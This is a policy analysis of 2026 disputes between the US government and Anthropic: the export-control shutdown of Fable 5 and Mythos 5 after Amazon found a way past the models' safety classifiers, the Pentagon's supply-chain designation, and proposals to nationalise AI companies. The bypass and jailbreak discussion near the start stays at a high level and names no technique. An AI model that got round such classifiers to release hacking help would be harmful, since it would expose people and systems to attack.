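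Fable 5 was intended for general use. Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests, monitored its use, and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. *Behold Mythos!* lists the blocked subjects as security, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. The homework assistant would have a similar margin if it refused to write even one paragraph, in case the pupil was assembling an essay from separate requests.

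Such a margin annoys many honest users because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but blocks 2% of harmless ones. It would block about 200 harmless requests for every malicious one.

Anthropic said at the launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It hoped to keep them narrow, so that each unlocked only one behaviour, and to make a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, very hard to find.

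### Eighteen days

Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, found a way past Fable's safeguards within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

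The next day, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

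The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

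Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express, said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of Mythos, Fable "and future models". In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in writing a voluntary industry standard.

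The temporary control on two products thus led to lasting commitments about future products. To enforce them, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

### What officials feared

The government mainly worried that the bypass would give ordinary customers the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described the result as an operable cyber weapon. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they acted reluctantly after he refused. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve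 the issue.

In his letter, Lutnick gave another reason, the risk of the models reaching military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had been uneasy about this before Fable appeared. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, but the company later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that firm off when officials asked, but the episode damaged trust. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls.

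Very little evidence supports the claim that someone had already exploited the bypass. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

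Officials also complained that Anthropic had not honoured the executive order. The complaint is weak because agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, and Anthropic had no framework to join on 9 June. The company says it told the government about the release in advance and received explicit approval.

### Anthropic's answer

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor flaws. It later published tests showing that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could use a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

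Many outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter had more than 80 signatures within two days and nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are quite good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

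Stamos explained the difference in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. Mythos can search an enormous program for hours, find many flaws and combine them into a complete attack. Amazon had made Fable find individual flaws, but had not claimed to make it do what Mythos can. Any model that writes code must be able to find individual flaws to avoid writing insecure code itself, and GPT-5.5 would do the same work without being tricked.

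These experts were not entirely independent. Stamos works for an AI security start-up, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who also defended the company, had received Amazon's report from Anthropic. But their claim was specific enough to be refuted by one example of something dangerous that the bypass allowed and other models did not. The government has never publicly given such an example.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, CAISI's testers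 did not share the government's concern, at least afterwards.

The officials' best defence is that they could not have known this on 12 June. Anthropic's comparisons covered only what the bypass had produced so far, and someone who finds one way around a new safeguard may soon find a more serious one. That risk justified a few days of urgent testing and perhaps a short pause, but not the withdrawal of Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a bypass to do this kind of work. Only the worry about foreign intelligence services could justify withdrawing Mythos 5, and a ban on every foreign national was a very blunt response to that worry.

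The dispute matters because the benefit of a shutdown depends on how much it lowers the chance of an attack. Suppose eighteen days without the models cost customers and defenders $2 billion, and a catastrophic attack would cost $1 trillion. The shutdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. That is conceivable if the bypass gave attackers access to all of Mythos's capabilities. If they could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, the reduction would be close to zero, and the shutdown would not be worthwhile however severe the attack.

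Anthropic ended the dispute by training a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

### How using a model became an export

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to regulate goods, software and technical knowledge that could help foreign militaries. The Commerce Department's rules under the act also cover "deemed exports". If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

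Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and stays private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick used one to treat two AI models as controlled technology and every foreigner's use of them as an export.

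Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power Commerce had never used before, to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied that rule to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Canadians with no ties to military intelligence.

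The harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if Commerce could already control remote access.

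Commerce could reply that access can slowly transfer the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the readable source code from it. If the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

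Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein's theory is closer to what officials feared, but it mostly supports blocking dangerous answers, which Fable's classifiers already did. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that the classifiers did not work well enough, which is what the two sides disputed.

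Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court much less reason to rule on the order.

### Licences and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which officials forbid someone to publish before a court has found anything unlawful. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the panel's reasoning is influential but not binding.

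Publishing model weights resembles publishing code because both give the public a file. But programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, while nobody reads billions of weights. Access to a hosted model raises a different issue because the customer receives text. Legion's lawsuit argued that Fable's answers deserved protection as informational materials.

Even if weights are speech, the government could probably license them. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court accepted that a state could require films to be approved in advance, under strict conditions. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film was unprotected. A licensing law for weights could include similar conditions and state its criteria precisely. The June order had none of these features. Commerce set no deadline for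 itself, and Anthropic would have had to start any lawsuit while its models stayed offline.

A law can also avoid much of this problem by regulating companies instead of approving models. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes a supporter of this approach who expects courts to be less hostile to rules about how a developer operates. American state laws on advanced AI mostly work this way.

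### Permission without published rules

The order soon affected OpenAI, which had not received an order itself. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said he was working towards general release as fast as he could. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

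Formally, OpenAI had volunteered, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government.

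Companies had to seek this approval without knowing how to get it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

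Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers might deliberately train their models to do badly on it. But officials could keep the test secret and still publish the deadlines, the names of the people who decide, and how to appeal. Without these, outsiders cannot tell a cautious decision from a political one. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical government that approves one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other.

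Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started relying on the product. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government has no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Anthropic's eventual fix suggests one. A regulator with narrower powers could have ordered the company to block the technique within a week and left the rest of Fable running.

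### What written laws would do instead

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

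Under these laws, a developer that follows its framework and files the required reports can release a model without asking permission. The laws would probably not have required a report about the Fable bypass, at least in California, where the definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. Fines are also small for companies of this size. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to be covered.

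They mainly provide evidence. If a company has published what it will test and an auditor has checked whether it did, a government that later wants to restrict a model can act on better information than a phone call. Audits would be the most useful, because frameworks and incident reports depend on the developer's honesty.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was too imprecise. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already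 before Congress.

In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei had asked for a stronger power, arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found that it presented "unacceptable risks". A risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. In the earlier example, a shutdown was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar attack by 0.2 percentage points, but few judges would call a catastrophe imminent on that evidence. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, which the draft provides by having a judge decide instead of a minister.

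| | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal | Would it reach a malicious developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The Commerce Secretary | An assessment the government has not published | A lawsuit, while the model stays off | Only one that officials know about and that gives foreigners access |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA decides which models are covered; the developer decides whether to take part | A classified test | None published | No, because it can decline |
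| California's SB 53 | The developer decides on release; the state can sue over violations | The developer's framework and incident reports | The courts | Only a large one, and only to demand documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with faster reports | The courts | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer decides on release; auditors check its compliance | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | The courts | A large one, with a better chance of exposing lies |
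| Anthropic's draft bill | A court | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A higher court | Only if the government finds it in time |

The government can act quickly even if it needs a court decision. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for one, if necessary without first hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Such an order could have taken Fable offline on 12 June almost as quickly as Lutnick's letter did, and the government would then have had to present its evidence within about two weeks. Instead, Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, and no judge examined the evidence against them.

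Acting quickly matters less for a hosted model, which the company can still switch off, than for published weights. Requiring proof of imminent catastrophe might therefore be reasonable for hosted models but far too demanding when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

### Stopping a malicious developer

All six measures work mainly on companies that obey the law and want to stay in business. A cult or criminal group that secretly retrains an open-weight model releases no product, has no customers and files no reports. Its revenue is far below the $500 million at which the main duties in California and New York begin. If all its members are American, they can use the model together without exporting anything. Under Anthropic's draft, a court could order the group to stop, but only after somebody had found it, and existing criminal law would usually apply by then.

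Executive Order 14409 addresses malicious actors in one short section, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter thieves, but it is unlikely to deter what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Licensing hosted models works better against malicious customers. It can keep a developer from selling a dangerous ability before its safeguards work. The benefit lasts only until customers can get the ability elsewhere, and the June order may have encouraged them to look for alternatives. Lawfare reports that a Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls, and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".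 If customers moved to open-weight models, the few malicious ones would be harder to monitor, as they would be under a ban on hosting K3.

Courts and published criteria protect against misuse of AI by officials who control which companies may sell it, but they don't make it easier to find a hidden group. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly make approval conditional on changes to what a model will say. Nothing suggests that Lutnick asked for this in June, and the commitments he obtained were about security. But the same administration was already fighting Anthropic in court after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

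## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions

The fight over military use began with a contract that the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic in July 2025. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years and was meant to bring AI into the department's work. Press accounts of what followed differ on some dates, but Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites the original letters and emails.

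By then the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers. Anthropic let these customers do things it forbade others to do, including some offensive hacking. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. However, Anthropic did train Claude's general behaviour and could train the next version differently, which later mattered in court.

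### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

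Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, recalled that Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable. Hegseth also reportedly said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might make the company supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

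Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are not strictly contradictory, because a supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy, but a department that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company it suspected to keep supplying it.

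At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider boycott.

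The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received it on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

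Anthropic estimated that these measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its contract.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and argued that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use is therefore making defence policy without being accountable to the public.

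Anthropic's two limits may be sensible, but another company's might not be. A supplier could refuse to help defend an ally its owner disliked, or drop its objection to surveillance for a higher price. Anyone who defends a private veto because they like how Anthropic uses it has to accept the veto in those cases too.

The Pentagon also worried that commanders could not plan operations if they had to ask Anthropic for exceptions to its prohibitions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time when it needed one. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record connected this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president,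 Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the incident made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

The incident is weak evidence for this fear. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and the court record contains no evidence that the company tried to stop it. But the broader worry does not depend on the incident. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

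"Veto" is still an exaggeration, because Anthropic could withhold only its own product. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. The switch took time. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that it was about two-thirds complete. Anthropic's refusal could obstruct the Pentagon for months, but not permanently. The government's argument would be much stronger if one company were far ahead of all the others, as the first developer of an AGI might be, because its refusal would then determine what the military could do.

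### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable to choose targets without a person to catch their mistakes. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but said that it had not accepted.

The Pentagon could answer that it tests its own weapons and understands war better than a software company does. Amodei granted the second point in an email to Michael, but said that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail. Manufacturers usually know their products' weaknesses better than customers do, and a manufacturer has good reason not to sell a product for a use in which it knows a weakness would be dangerous. But if testing showed that a model made fewer fatal mistakes than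 soldiers do, this argument would no longer hold, and Anthropic would need a different objection.

His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and do this for the whole population.

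Until now, the labor needed to compile profiles of people has protected them where the law does not. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to assemble a profile from purchased records. Profiling 250 million adults would then take about a million years of staff time, which no agency could attempt. If an AI could do the same work for a dollar a profile, profiling all of them would cost $250 million. These figures are invented, but they show how surveillance can become far more intrusive without any change in the law, so a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent it.

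The argument that privacy laws are out of date is a better reason for worry than the reliability argument, but it does less to justify giving a company the final say. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special authority to decide that Congress's privacy laws are out of date.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.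 They ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
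| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin found that the Pentagon's explanation kept changing. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that a future version would contain something harmful. Yet the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment because they wanted to make an example of a critic.

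The D.C. Circuit majority took the risk from future versions more seriously. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. They had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but held that intentions did not matter under the 2018 law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the same reading of the law could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to update its software or cut off customers who do not pay.

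The D.C. Circuit's finding on motive clears officials of punishing speech, but it is more worrying than Lin's contrary finding for anyone who relies on developers' restrictions. Anthropic might have avoided punishment by refusing quietly if Lin is right. But if the D.C. Circuit is right, a company can lose its military business, including its work for defence contractors, merely for openly keeping a lawful limit on its product. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice.

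Seventeen former national security officials similarly argued in a brief on 20 October that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C.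 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to grant the request because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order describes a leaked message to employees in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his opinion is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work.

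Elon Musk's xAI had signed before the deadline, and Google was close to a deal, according to Common Dreams. On 26 February more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits similar to Anthropic's on military use of Google's Gemini models. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) describes the letter. In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

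Despite the protest, the Pentagon was deploying Gemini, along with OpenAI's models, across its classified networks, according to Michael. Under Hegseth's January order, Google's contract should also have included the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic rejected. Anthropic's managers could refuse on behalf of the company, but Google's workers could only try to persuade their managers or resign.

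One company's refusal protects the public only weakly, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five companies could do the work, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is only 33%. If fear of a designation lowered each company's chance of refusing to 50%, that would fall to 3%.

### A state that removes restrictions

The Pentagon used its power to press Anthropic to remove its restrictions, whereas the argument for public control assumes that a government would use its power over AI to keep restrictions in place. This does not make the Pentagon a malicious actor, since it wanted the freedom to do anything lawful and nobody has shown that it planned to spy on Americans en masse or to let Claude choose whom to kill. But a restriction that a state can remove protects people from that state only if something else limits what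 the state may do.

In June the same administration took Claude Fable 5 off the market because it thought the model's safeguards were too weak. The two demands are compatible, because governments often keep weapons that they forbid to citizens. But this kind of public control leaves officials with the dangerous ability, and nationalisation could also leave no independent supplier to refuse them.

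Supporters of public control can reply that the case calls for better law and oversight, not for private companies to control the military. If Congress banned the mass analysis of purchased data and required a human to approve every lethal strike, "all lawful uses" would no longer include the two uses Anthropic rejected. A law would also bind OpenAI, Google and xAI, while Anthropic's contract could limit only the use of Claude. Amodei seems to agree about who should set the limits, since he argued in an interview on 28 February that Congress needed to do so (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

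The reply is right about who should decide, but the dispute shows how hard it is to enforce such laws against the officials they are meant to restrain. Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and the Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Lin found that Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed no alternatives, and that Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating with Anthropic.

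Anthropic, a rich company with good lawyers, still needed 17 days to get a temporary order from Judge Lin and more than five months to get a final ruling. Someone an agency had secretly profiled would probably never know they had grounds to sue. Anthropic could not warn them, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. A law against mass surveillance would therefore need judges or inspectors who could examine classified uses of AI without the Pentagon's permission.

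The government could also have better law without punishing companies that refuse. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon could have answered the complaint about a private veto by ending the contract and keeping Claude out of its weapons and intelligence systems. Hegseth's wider boycott would not have given elected officials any more control over military decisions, but it would have made the next company more afraid to refuse, even if Congress had not yet passed a law to protect the public.

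## Proposals to nationalise AI companies

Nationalisation would give the state direct control over AI companies. A government that owned Anthropic, for example, would not have needed to threaten it over a contract. In 2026, American politicians with very different views took up some version of the idea. Most were concerned with wealth, jobs and corporate power, and only occasionally mentioned malicious actors.

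### From full ownership to a small stake

The most complete proposal is *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. They would turn the two companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. They are responding to a commercial risk, since they expect the companies to collapse if investors stop believing in future profits.

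Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, that would take half of each leading AI company. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), the companies would pay this as a one-time tax in shares, which a public fund would hold along with voting rights and board seats. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* adds that citizens would get a 5% annual dividend.

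President Trump has been more open to the idea than many of his allies. In June, he described a public "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The next day, Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, was warning against nationalisation. When TIME later asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of his company and suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund (Mint, 2026, *‘Maybe I should do it’*).

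The US government already owns parts of many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank. The stakes include about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The government has a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions.

| Form | Example | What the state gets | Could it use this to prevent malicious use? |
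|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | OpenAI and Anthropic as federal agencies | The weights, the servers and the staff | Yes, if its own security is good |
| Government-led project | Private laboratories merged under defence contracts | Command of research and security | Yes, at the laboratories that join |
| Large voting stake | Senator Sanders's bill | Votes and board seats | Partly, by pressing for delays or better security |
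| Golden share | US Steel | A veto over listed decisions | Only if the list includes releasing a model |
| Small non-voting stake | A passive 5% of OpenAI | Money | No |

To prevent malicious use, a state needs control over the weights and the decision to release them, which a share of the profits does not provide. Half the votes would not be quite enough either, because the fund could block shareholder proposals but would need an ally to pass its own.

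A government can also gain influence over AI companies without owning them. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines two officials visiting each leading laboratory and politely asking to follow its progress. They would probably also mention the legal consequences of refusing, possibly under existing export controls on technology with military uses. The post regards nationalisation as too clumsy to be realistic, especially if AGI is close. Informal visits would be cheap and quick, but they would also avoid scrutiny by courts, Congress and the press.

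### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government-led AGI project in his June 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he clearly also thinks the alternatives are worse.

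Aschenbrenner writes that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for the computers, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Private companies would still sell civilian products after the most dangerous period.

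His argument about security is the most relevant to malicious actors. He thinks no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, because protecting the model weights would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres. Without these measures, he expects superintelligence to reach dozens of rogue states. He also argues that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI were improving every week.

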